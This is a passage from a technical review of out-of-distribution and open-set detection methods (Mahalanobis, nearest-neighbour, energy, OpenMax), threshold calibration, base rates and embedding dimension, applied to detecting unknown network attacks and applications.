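Real clusters are often stretched, with more spread in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a displacement is relative to that spread:

$$d_M(h, \mu_c) = \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each coordinate and how much coordinates vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation before combining the differences.

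Suppose a class has its centre at the origin and variances of 4 and 0.25, so its standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The ranking of two points then reverses:

| Embedding | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 |

With a threshold of 2, the Euclidean rule rejects the first point and accepts the second, and the Mahalanobis rule does the opposite.

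Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this score to networks that had already been through ordinary softmax training. They estimated the class centres and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, from the training embeddings. Their justification starts from Gaussian clusters, for which

$$\log p(h \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_M(h, \mu_c)^2 + \text{constant}$$

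Expanding the squared Mahalanobis distance gives a term $h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ that is the same for every class. This term cancels in the softmax, leaving logits that are linear in $h$, as in the last layer of a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier is therefore compatible with Gaussian clusters, but its embeddings need not form them. The cancelled term grows as an embedding moves away from all the classes, so Mahalanobis distance keeps information that the softmax probabilities lose.

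Lee and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknown ones. The false-accept rate was 67.5% with softmax confidence and 45.5% with Mahalanobis distance. It fell to 3.6% when they also perturbed each input slightly and combined scores from several layers, so most of the improvement came from these additions.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Mahalanobis score on 44 image networks and found that its assumptions often fail. In networks where it performed poorly, the embeddings had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and their spread differed between classes. Inputs with long embeddings got high rejection scores whether they were known or not, so unknown inputs with short embeddings were accepted as known. Scaling every embedding to length 1 before estimating the covariance improved detection across the networks. For a network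 trained to give unknown inputs short embeddings, as Objectosphere does, the same scaling would remove the difference in length that separates known from unknown inputs.

Müller and Hein also describe the relative Mahalanobis score, a variant for unknown inputs that resemble known ones. It fits one extra Gaussian to all the training data together and subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian from the squared distance to the nearest class.

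The covariance matrix can be hard to estimate. With 512 dimensions it contains 131,328 separate numbers, and a matrix estimated from 512 or fewer examples has no inverse. A shared matrix avoids this for rare classes by pooling the examples of all classes, but it treats every cluster as having the same shape.

### Nearest neighbours

A rule can also avoid describing clusters at all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all embeddings to length 1 and use the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

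$$s_k(x) = \lVert \bar h - \bar h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \bar h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A large distance means that few training examples lie near the input. The method works for clusters of any shape and for classes that form several separate clusters, such as an application whose uploads look very different from its downloads. Sun and colleagues chose it after a statistical test showed that the embeddings of each class in their networks were not Gaussian.

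Scaling the embeddings to length 1 is essential. In a test where the known classes came from ImageNet, the false-accept rate was about 99% without scaling and 38% with it. Known images had longer embeddings than unknown ones, so two images of the same class could lie far apart.

Rare classes limit the choice of $k$. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If a traffic class has only 11 training flows and $k$ is 50, the 50 nearest neighbours must include flows from other classes, so the rule would tend to reject the rare class's own flows. The rule must also keep the training embeddings in memory, although a random 1% of them worked about as well on ImageNet.

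### Energy

The energy score uses the logits instead of distances. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

with an optional temperature that they usually leave at 1. Known inputs should have large logits and therefore low energy. The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, and adding the largest logit removes much of the difference between known and unknown inputs. In one of their examples, a known and an unknown image had softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

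Energy makes no assumption about cluster shape, but it detects unknown inputs only if they produce small logits. In the toy classifier, the typical video flow has energy −3.05, the unknown flow at the origin −1.10 and the unknown flow at (12, 6) −12.0. A threshold of −2 rejects the flow at the origin, but any threshold that rejects the flow at (12, 6) also rejects the typical video flow.

Liu and colleagues argue that lower energy corresponds to a higher probability density of the inputs. Ordinary softmax training doesn't enforce this, because adding 100 to every logit of an input lowers its energy by 100 and leaves the softmax loss unchanged. The evidence for the energy score is therefore mainly empirical.

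Sun and colleagues compared the scores on the same softmax-trained networks, averaging over several sets of unknown images:

| Score | CIFAR-10: false-accept rate | CIFAR-10: AUROC | ImageNet: false-accept rate | ImageNet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 0.909 | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| Energy | 38.0% | 0.931 | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 0.865 | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.2% | 0.946 | 54.7% | 0.844 |

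These averages combine very different results. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house-number images and nearest neighbours accepted 28%, but for photographs of scenes, Mahalanobis distance accepted 84% and nearest neighbours 48%. The training loss also matters, since nearest-neighbour scoring did poorly with CLAD, which gathers benign traffic around one centre.

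### OpenMax

OpenMax, by Bendale and Boult, turns distances into a probability that the input is unknown. It works on the vector of logits, and its class centre is the mean logit vector of the training examples that the network classified correctly. For each class, Bendale and Boult take the 20 examples furthest from the centre and fit a Weibull distribution to their distances. This distribution comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. The fitted curve is

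$$F_c(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d - \tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}\right) \quad \text{for } d > \tau_c$$

and zero for smaller distances. The parameters $\tau_c$, $\lambda_c$ and $\kappa_c$ set its starting point, width and shape. $F_c(d)$ is close to 1 when an input lies further from the centre than almost any training example of the class.

For a new input, OpenMax reduces the ten largest logits according to these values and gives what it removes to an added "unknown" class:

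$$\hat z_c = z_c\,\big(1 - r_c F_c(d_c)\big), \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_c (z_c - \hat z_c)$$

The weight $r_c$ is 0.9 for the class with the largest logit, 0.8 for the next and so on. Suppose the two largest logits are 12 and 6, the rest are near zero, and $F_c$ is 0.99 for both classes. The two logits fall to 1.3 and 1.2, and the unknown class receives 15.4, which gives it by far the highest softmax probability. If both distances were below $\tau_c$, the logits would stay the same. OpenMax rejects an input when the unknown class has the highest probability or when the highest probability is below a threshold.

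Bendale and Boult printed the formula with $1 - F_c$ in place of $F_c$. Used as printed, it would penalise inputs close to the centre instead of distant ones, so an implementation should use the form above.

The fit uses only the largest distances in each class, called the tail, so the distances near the centre can have any distribution. Each class still has a single centre, and distance counts equally in every direction. The size of the tail is a compromise, because when Bendale and Boult increased it beyond 20 examples, OpenMax rejected more unknown images but also more known ones.

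In a test on 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more of them correctly than a softmax threshold did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. The test included 15,000 synthetic patterns designed to fool the network. OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting these, so its gain on natural unknown images alone may be different.

OpenMax needed changes to work on network traffic. *VAEMax* (Qiu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets the tail to 5% of each class's flows, with a minimum of ten. It also adds a factor that weakens the reduction of the logits, because without it OpenMax rejected every flow. This probably happened because *VAEMax* revises the logits of all classes, not just the top ten. A known flow is far from every centre except its own, so part of every other class's logit is moved to the unknown class.

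### Setting the threshold from known inputs

The usual way to set a threshold needs no unknown inputs. The designer first chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $q$, the share of known inputs that the rule may reject. The designer then computes the rejection scores of $n$ known inputs not used in training and sets $\theta$ to the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-q) \rceil$ in ascending order. With 1,000 held-out flows and $q$ = 5%, that is the 951st smallest score. Training flows would give too low a threshold, because center loss has pulled those flows towards their centres.

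*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this procedure. If new known inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the false-alarm rate is at most $q$ on average over possible held-out sets. The rate for a particular set can exceed $q$. With 1,000 held-out flows, it usually lies between 3.7% and 6.4%.

*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* removes most of this risk by setting a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. To keep the rate below 5% with 90% probability, the designer would set the threshold to reject only about 4% of 1,000 held-out flows.

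A single threshold treats classes unequally if some are more spread out than others. Suppose video and gaming are equally common and every wrongly rejected flow is video. A 5% overall false-alarm rate then means 10% for video and none for gaming. The threshold is also too loose for the tight gaming cluster, so unknown flows that fall near it are accepted. Bendale and Boult fit a separate distribution to each class for this reason, and Qiu and colleagues use one threshold per class in the second stage of their traffic classifier. However, each class then needs enough held-out examples. A 5% false-alarm rate requires at least 19, which is more than the smallest attack classes in Lycos2017 contain.

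These guarantees no longer hold when the known data change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate but measured 19.4% on test data, and attributes the increase to a shift between the training and test data. The experiments used images, text and documents, not network traffic.

### Center loss with Mahalanobis rejection

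Kanaoka, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2022), in *Applying Center Loss to Multidimensional Feature Space*, applied center loss to the 512-dimensional layer just before the output of a ResNet34, a standard image network, and trained the network with center loss and softmax loss together. They then fitted a separate Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. The network predicts a class for each new image, and the rule rejects the image if its Mahalanobis distance to that class falls outside the Gaussian's 95% interval.

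They chose six classes at random as known, used the other four as unknown, and averaged the macro-F1 over five trials:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.768 | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| OpenMax | 0.798 | 0.737 | 0.623 |
| CROSR | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.668 |
| GDFR | 0.821 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| CGDL | 0.837 | 0.776 | 0.655 |
| Center loss and Mahalanobis distance | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.715 |

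CROSR, GDFR and CGDL also train the network to reconstruct its input. The new method beats the best of them by 6.4 points on MNIST, but by only 0.4 on SVHN and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Those two leads are smaller than the baselines' standard deviations, which are 4.0 and 2.4 points. Kanaoka and colleagues suggest that center loss helps less when the images within a class vary a lot.

The experiment can't show how much center loss contributed. Kanaoka and colleagues copied the baseline figures from an earlier paper and report no run of their own network without center loss, so the gain could come from the network, the Mahalanobis rule or the loss. They also set the threshold by assuming that the embeddings are Gaussian, so the true false-alarm rate may not be 5%. Their printed distance formula omits the inverse of the covariance matrix, probably because of a misprint, and would give more weight instead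 of less to directions in which the embeddings vary more.

### Why the threshold promises nothing about unknown inputs

The percentile rule uses only the scores of known inputs, so it controls how often the classifier rejects known inputs but not how often it accepts unknown ones. With $q$ at 5%, the classifier accepts 95% of an unknown application's flows if their embeddings are distributed exactly like those of known traffic. At the same threshold and false-alarm rate, it accepts none of them if they all lie far from every centre.

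*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) likewise states that known data are enough to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, but that trading false alarms off against missed detections would require unknown data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which concerns unsafe inputs to language models, proves a bound on false alarms and states that this bound does not limit missed detections.

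Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that even if known and unknown inputs never overlap, no method trained on known inputs alone can guarantee good detection in general. A guarantee becomes possible if a minimum distance separates the two groups. Distance-based scores rely on such a gap in the embedding, which choosing a threshold cannot create.

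Some designers use sample unknown inputs to choose settings, as Bendale and Boult did for OpenMax. They present this as a rough calibration, since nobody can tune a threshold to every possible unknown class. Tuning on the test data is worse, because a threshold that looks ideal there may be hard to reproduce on real traffic, which is far more varied. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists such tuning among ten common pitfalls and reports at least three of them in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences.

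### Rare attacks and the base rate

When attacks are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. If 1,000,000 flows contain 100 unknown attacks, a detector that catches 95% of the attacks raises 95 true alerts. It also raises false alerts on 5% of the other 999,900 flows, or 49,995, so only about one alert in 527 is real.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacks and $D$ the share of them that the detector catches, then

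$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1 - \pi)\,q}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false-alarm rate $q$ dominates the result:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The table is generous, because it keeps detection at 95% throughout. In practice a stricter threshold also misses more attacks.

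Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *Base-Rate Fallacy* (2000). In his example, which Beznosov reproduces in *Intrusion Detection* (2012), a system records a million events a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if the system detects every intrusion, the false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alerts to be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates around 1 in 100 and that few reached 1 in 1,000.

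AUROC can hide this problem. A detector that catches every attack at false-alarm rates of 1% or more has an AUROC of at least 0.99, even if it catches none at lower rates such as 0.1%.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to calibrate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 held-out known flows. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score among them, so one unusual flow determines it.

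## How many dimensions the embedding needs

Embeddings in this field range from 2 dimensions to 512. Wen and colleagues used both sizes when they introduced center loss, 2 for plots of digits and 512 for recognising faces. On geometric grounds, $C$ known classes probably need roughly $C$ dimensions. With far fewer, the classes crowd together and an unknown input can easily land near a class centre by chance. Adding more has little downside, but it does not recover information that the encoder has discarded. Researchers have rarely measured these effects directly.

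### What very few dimensions offer

A two- or three-dimensional embedding can be plotted directly, so the plot shows the same distances that the rejection rule uses. Miller and colleagues use one dimension per known class, so they got a three-dimensional plot by training on three classes: trains, buses and bicycles. After softmax training, the known classes form wide clusters that are hard to tell apart from the unknown classes, bears and possums. After training with Class Anchor Clustering, the clusters are tighter and the unknown classes are easier to tell apart from them.

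Distances also take less computation with fewer dimensions, but the saving is trivial for rules with one centre per class. Comparing a flow with 12 centres takes about 6,000 multiplications at 512 dimensions and 36 at three, while the CLOSR network of Wilkie and colleagues needs about 6 million operations per flow to produce its embeddings. Centres also need little storage. Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026), in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, put a 512-dimensional centre at about 2 kilobytes. The storage saving matters for nearest-neighbour rules, which keep the training embeddings. For 900,000 flows, these embeddings take up 1.8 gigabytes at 512 dimensions and 11 megabytes at three.

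A low-dimensional embedding helps most when a rule fits a separate covariance matrix to each class, as some Mahalanobis rules do. In $d$ dimensions the matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate numbers, which is 6 at three dimensions, 36 at eight and 8,256 at 128. A class with $n$ examples varies in at most $n-1$ directions around its mean, so 11 flows give an invertible matrix only up to 10 dimensions. At 10 dimensions, the 11 flows supply 110 coordinates for estimating 55 numbers, compared with 33 coordinates for 6 numbers at three dimensions.

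Mahdavi and Carvalho (2024), in *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection*, use three dimensions in their training loss. They reduce the mean embedding of each class to three principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and then push these points outwards and away from one another. They argue that this leaves fewer variables to optimise, makes plotting easier and gives distances less sensitive to noise. However, unknown inputs may differ from the known classes in other directions.

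### Room for the class centres

Suppose the network scales embeddings to length 1, so that only directions matter, and let $u_1, \dots, u_C$ be the directions of the class centres. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0 \le \Big\lVert \sum_i u_i \Big\rVert^2 = C + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

The last sum has $C(C-1)$ terms, so the average cosine between two classes is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The largest cosine cannot be below the average, so in the best possible arrangement every pair has a cosine of exactly $-1/(C-1)$. Three classes then lie 120° apart in a plane, and four lie 109.5° apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron seen from its centre. Long softmax training tends towards the same arrangement, which is part of neural collapse.

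This arrangement needs $C-1$ dimensions. If every pair has cosine $-1/(C-1)$, a weighted sum of the directions has squared length

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i a_i u_i \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{C\sum_i a_i^2 - \big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{C-1}$$

which is zero only when all the weights are equal. The directions therefore satisfy just one linear relation, that they add up to zero, and so they span $C-1$ dimensions.

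In $d$ dimensions, at most $d+1$ directions can all be more than 90° apart. If we take one direction and remove its component from all the others, the others remain more than 90° apart from one another but lie in one dimension fewer. Each such step removes one direction and one dimension, until a single dimension is left, which has room for only two directions. If angles of exactly 90° are also allowed, the maximum rises to $2d$, which the $d$ axes and their opposites reach.

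Beyond $2d$ directions there is no general formula. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, list the cases for which mathematicians have proved the best arrangement. They include ten directions in three and in four dimensions. In two dimensions, the best arrangement is equal spacing around a circle. For ten classes, this gives:

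| Dimensions | Smallest possible value of the largest cosine | Angle between nearest classes | Distance between nearest centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 36° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 66° | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 80° | 1.29 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 9 or more | −0.11 | 96° | 1.49 |

The first five dimensions give most of the gain. Many classes also fit into far fewer than $C-1$ dimensions if slightly smaller angles are acceptable. Cohn and colleagues prove that 288 directions can be at least 75° apart in 16 dimensions, and that 4,224 directions can be at least 82° apart in 64 dimensions. The 102 web services in Abbasi's classifier would therefore fit easily into 16 dimensions, although training may not find such a good arrangement.

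Wilkie and colleagues give crowding as a reason for modelling only benign traffic on CLAD's sphere. They print the best cosine for $N_c$ attack classes plus benign traffic as $1/(N_c+1)$, which would put the classes less than 90° apart, but the derivation above gives $-1/N_c$. With enough dimensions, the classes can always stay slightly more than 90° apart, though the angle shrinks towards 90° as classes are added.

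Networks that use straight-line distance can also fit more classes by spreading the centres over a larger region. When Chen and colleagues trained their reciprocal-point method on more known classes, the classes occupied a wider region and the learned margin $R$ grew. The wider spread helps only if the clusters grow more slowly than the region.

### Accepting unknown inputs by chance

When the embedding has few dimensions, an unknown input can also fall near a class centre by chance. Suppose its embedding points in a random direction, and the rule accepts it if its cosine with a class centre exceeds 0.9, an angle below 25.8°. In two dimensions the accepted arc covers 51.7 of the 360 degrees, or 14.4%. In three dimensions the accepted region is a cap of height 0.1 on a sphere of height 2. The area of a slice of a sphere is proportional to its thickness, so the cap covers 5% of the surface.

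In $d$ dimensions, the points of the sphere with cosine $t$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Adding up these slices gives the share of accepted directions:

$$P = \frac{\int_{0.9}^{1} (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dt}{\int_{-1}^{1} (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dt}$$

Inside the cap, $1-t^2$ is at most 0.19, so adding two dimensions divides the numerator by more than five. The last column of the table assumes ten centres in the best possible arrangement.

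| Dimensions | Accepted by one given centre | Accepted by any of ten centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 0.00004% | 0.0004% |

In two dimensions, every direction is within 18° of one of the ten centres, so the rule rejects nothing. Tighter clusters would allow a stricter threshold, but each class would have to fit within 0.18° of its centre for the rule to accept only 1% of directions.

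Straight-line distance behaves the same way. If unknown embeddings are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $R$, an acceptance region of radius $R/4$ inside it contains $(1/4)^d$ of them. That is 6% in two dimensions, 1.6% in three and less than one in a billion in 16.

Real unknown inputs are not spread evenly, although CLOSR's score assumes that they are and that the cosine between a zero-day flow and a class centre therefore follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Wilkie and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.957 between zero-day flows and the benign centre in a CLAD model. A threshold of 0.9 would accept nearly all of these flows, while the calculation for 16 dimensions predicts fewer than one in a million. The calculation shows how a low dimension lets in more unknown inputs when they have nothing in common with the known classes, but it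 cannot predict how many a real classifier accepts when its encoder maps them towards a centre.

Wilkie and colleagues also measured the rank of the embeddings, which is the number of independent directions they span. The normalised rank, presumably the rank divided by the embedding dimension, was 0.0625 for known traffic and 0.4375 for two attack classes that they left out of training. They do not state the dimension, but these figures equal 1/16 and 7/16, which would fit a 16-dimensional embedding where known traffic spans one direction and the left-out attacks span seven. CLAD should produce one direction for known traffic, since its loss pushes benign flows and known attacks to opposite poles, which lie on a single line.

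Wilkie and colleagues take the difference as support for their assumption that zero-day flows spread widely over the sphere. This support is weak because rank counts the directions in which the embeddings vary, not how far they extend in each. Zero-day flows can vary in seven directions and still lie in a small patch near the benign centre, as the measured distances indicate.

The difference in rank suggests a use for extra dimensions. If known traffic hardly varies in most of them, even a small displacement there would produce a large Mahalanobis distance. A two-dimensional embedding would have almost no spare dimensions for this. Wilkie and colleagues did not test a Mahalanobis score.

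### Information that the encoder discards

If two flows have the same embedding, no rejection score can tell them apart, however many dimensions the embedding has. For example, an encoder that places an unknown file-transfer application on the video centre because it uses only packet size would still place it there with 512 outputs.

Training on known classes favours the features that separate those classes, and the encoder can drop others with little effect on the loss. Compactness makes this worse because, if every class shrinks to a point, the $C$ points fit into $C-1$ dimensions and the known inputs don't use the rest of a wide embedding.

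*Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) illustrates this with synthetic images. A small network learned to tell blue circles from red rectangles perfectly within a few passes through the data. Either colour or shape would have been enough, but the paper concludes that colour probably influenced the embedding more. Too few dimensions is an unlikely explanation, because the network's convolutional layer passed on 10,240 numbers per image. An encoder like this would probably place red circles, a class it had never seen, close to the red rectangles.

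*Know Yourself Better* (2024) compares two classifiers trained on synthetic shapes, one of which had learned more varied features. That classifier was better at detecting unknown classes, whether scored by softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance or embedding length. It had also retained more information about shape. When both were trained further on images that differed only in shape, with the first convolutional layer frozen, it reached 83% accuracy and the other reached 73%.

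The same paper trained seven classifiers on CIFAR-100 photographs, using different numbers of classes. Those trained on more classes were better at detecting a group of classes left out of training, which the paper attributes to more diverse features. This evidence is weaker because the classifiers with more classes also had more training data. It still suggests that training on more kinds of known traffic may improve rejection more than widening the embedding.

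The choice of layer also matters. *OpenGAN* (2021) found that known and unknown images were more mixed together in scatter plots of the logits than in plots of the layer just before them, so a rule that uses logits, such as OpenMax, may start from a poorer embedding. The paper also reduced 512-dimensional embeddings to 50 principal components without losing performance, so much of the wider layer was redundant for this purpose. A network trained with only 50 dimensions might not do as well, because the original network had all 512 available during training.

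Some methods, such as the malware detector CADE, also train the network to rebuild its input from the embedding, which pushes the encoder to keep information that classification does not need. The dimension matters more directly in these methods, because a narrow embedding limits how much of the input the network can recover.

### Sizes that researchers have used

Many open-set methods set the embedding dimension equal to the number of known classes, which is one more than the best arrangement requires. Others use the standard width of an image network.

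| Method | Known classes | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CADE, on network attacks | 3 | 3 |
| CADE, on Android malware | 7 | 7 |
| ii-loss | 6 | 6 |
| Class Anchor Clustering, on TinyImageNet | 20 | 20 |
| Softmax network of Vaze and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | 6 | 128 |
| Vein recognition by Pilarek and colleagues | about 420 | 128 to 512 |
| Center loss for faces | 17,189 | 512 |

CADE compresses 1,340 features of an Android app to 7 numbers, through layers of 512, 128 and 32 units. For network flows, it compresses 83 features to 3 numbers, through layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. CADE's sensitivity tests covered the margin, the weight of the contrastive loss and the rejection threshold, but not the embedding dimension.

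Hassen and Chan recommend choosing the dimension by experiment. In their experiments with ii-loss, they saw no significant improvement from using more dimensions than known classes, but they give no figures. They judged each size by its accuracy on known classes, which can level off while the detection of unknown classes is still changing. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the dimension needed to reject unknown classes.

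Pilarek and colleagues do report a sweep with open-set measures. Their system recognises people from infrared images of their finger veins, and rejects a finger if the cosine between its embedding and the nearest class centre is too low. The dataset has 600 fingers from 100 people, about 70% of whom are known. The equal error rate in the table is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

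| Embedding dimension | AUROC | OSCR | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.9974 | 0.9945 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 0.9955 | 0.9920 | 1.8% |
| 384 | 0.9930 | 0.9846 | 3.2% |
| 512 | 0.9966 | 0.9924 | 1.6% |

Performance did not change steadily with embedding size. The smallest embedding did best and the one with 384 dimensions did worst, but the figures are averages over three random splits with no measure of spread, so the differences may be noise. Chance acceptance is already negligible at 128 dimensions, so on geometric grounds, adding more should not help. At most 256 classes can all be at least 90° apart in 128 dimensions, so some of the 420 classes must be closer than that, but this evidently did no harm.

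The sweep cannot show how the dimension affects speed. Its accuracy and running-time columns repeat the four pairs of values the paper gives elsewhere for four network designs, which looks like a copying error.

None of these experiments compares unknown-class detection across embedding sizes between 2 and 16, the range where size should matter most, given the geometry. A useful test on traffic would leave out several attack classes in turn and train otherwise identical encoders with, say, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 dimensions.

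### Two-dimensional embeddings and t-SNE plots

Many papers plot higher-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions, often with t-SNE, an algorithm that tends to keep near neighbours in the embedding close together. These plots can look just like plots of a two-dimensional embedding, but a rejection rule does not use the distances in them.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot does not always show how strongly the data cluster. In one of its examples, the plot has two clear clusters although all the points are almost equally far apart in the original data. The paper also proves that t-SNE can never draw one point very far from all the others. In its experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside the clusters. In open-set recognition, an unknown flow far from every class centre, which a distance rule would easily reject, may therefore appear in the middle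 of a known class in the plot.

Plots can also hide clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show. Changing the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours considered for each point, did not solve the problem. Better optimisation didn't solve it either, because a lower t-SNE loss doesn't mean the plot shows the clusters better.

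Chen and colleagues present a t-SNE plot of their aircraft embeddings as proof that reciprocal points work. The unknown aircraft are in the middle of the plot, with the known aircraft around them and the reciprocal points among the unknown. This matches the theory, but being in the middle of a t-SNE plot is poor evidence of being in the middle of the embedding. The AUROC gains on the same aircraft are much better evidence that reciprocal points work.

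Wilkie and colleagues use t-SNE to compare CLAD with the ordinary contrastive loss. Benign and malicious flows overlap somewhat in the contrastive plot and separate cleanly in the CLAD plot. The measured difference is smaller. A nearest-neighbour classifier had a mean recall of 0.877 on the contrastive embedding and 0.888 on the CLAD embedding, and linear classifiers could separate the attack classes in both.

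Plots of genuine two-dimensional embeddings are more trustworthy, but they show a different network from the one a system would use. Vaze and colleagues trained the same classifier with 128 dimensions and, for plotting, with 2, and found that embedding lengths behaved differently in the two-dimensional version. One reason is that a softmax classifier with three or more classes, two dimensions and no biases generally gives equal logits only at the origin, so the network has to shorten the embedding to spread its probability evenly over all the classes. With 128 dimensions and six classes, an embedding can move in 123 directions without changing any difference between logits. Two-dimensional plots may therefore exaggerate how close unknown inputs lie to the origin. Consistent with this, Xia and colleagues found that almost all unknown images lay closer to the middle than known ones in two dimensions,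 but a smaller majority did in 128.

Hassen and Chan plot pairs of coordinates from their six-dimensional embedding. Leaving out coordinates never increases the distance between two points, so points that are far apart in a plot are also far apart in the embedding. Points that overlap in a plot may still be separated in the other four dimensions.

A histogram or cumulative curve of distances to the nearest centre, computed in the full embedding, avoids these problems for any number of dimensions. Wilkie and colleagues plotted such curves for distance to the benign centre. With the contrastive loss, many known attacks lay closer to the centre than a substantial share of benign flows did, so a distance rule would work badly, although the t-SNE plot of the same kind of model had shown two distinct clusters with some overlap.

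## Results on unknown attacks and applications in network traffic

Researchers have tested many open-set classifiers on network traffic, but most studies change the neural network, the loss and the rejection rule at once. Their results therefore show how well the whole system works, but rarely how much a clustering loss contributes. The results also depend heavily on how researchers recorded the traffic and divided it into training and test data.

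### Unknown attacks

*Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a 2021 paper, applied center loss directly to attacks. The bibliographic database dblp now lists it as withdrawn, without giving a reason, so its results can't count as evidence for center loss. The paper trained a network with softmax loss plus center loss and used OpenMax to reject unknown classes. Its data were NF-BoT-IoT-v2 (a collection of attacks on networked devices) and Gas Pipeline (traffic from an industrial control system). It reported detecting unknown classes about as well as the best existing method and classifying traffic better overall.

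In *Unknown DDoS Attack Detection with Fuzzy C-Means Clustering*, Nguyen, Kao and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network with a two-dimensional output on the Wednesday traffic of CICIDS2017, which contains benign flows and attacks, mostly denial-of-service. They used the spatial location constraint loss, which combines center loss with a term that keeps the class centres on a ring. The network labelled traffic from the same day with 99.8% accuracy.

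The unknown attacks came from that dataset's Friday traffic, which has different attacks on the same test network, and from CICDDoS2019, a collection of denial-of-service attacks recorded on another test network. The neural network alone reached 79.1% accuracy on the Friday traffic but did far worse on CICDDoS2019, where it classified the new attacks as normal traffic.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a second step, fuzzy c-means, a clustering algorithm that gives each flow a degree of membership in every cluster. For an embedding $h_i$ and cluster centres $v_j$, the membership is

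$$u_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sum_k \left(\lVert h_i - v_j \rVert / \lVert h_i - v_k \rVert\right)^{2/(m-1)}}$$

where $m$ controls the fuzziness. With $m = 2$ and two clusters, a flow at distances 1 and 3 from the centres has memberships of 0.9 and 0.1, while a flow far from both has about 0.5 in each. The system sends flows that look like outliers to network experts, who label them, and then trains further on the labelled flows.

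The system flagged more than 99% of the CICDDoS2019 flows but only 8.2% of the Friday flows. These rates count attacks and benign traffic together, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. The network had mislabelled 21% of the Friday flows, so the second step missed at least about 60% of these errors. The headline accuracy of 99.7% on unknown attacks was measured after the extra training, when the attacks were no longer unknown.

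The gap between the two test sets suggests that the system reacts more to a new network than to new attacks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low Friday rate to the similar recording environment and note that the two collections also differ in their features.

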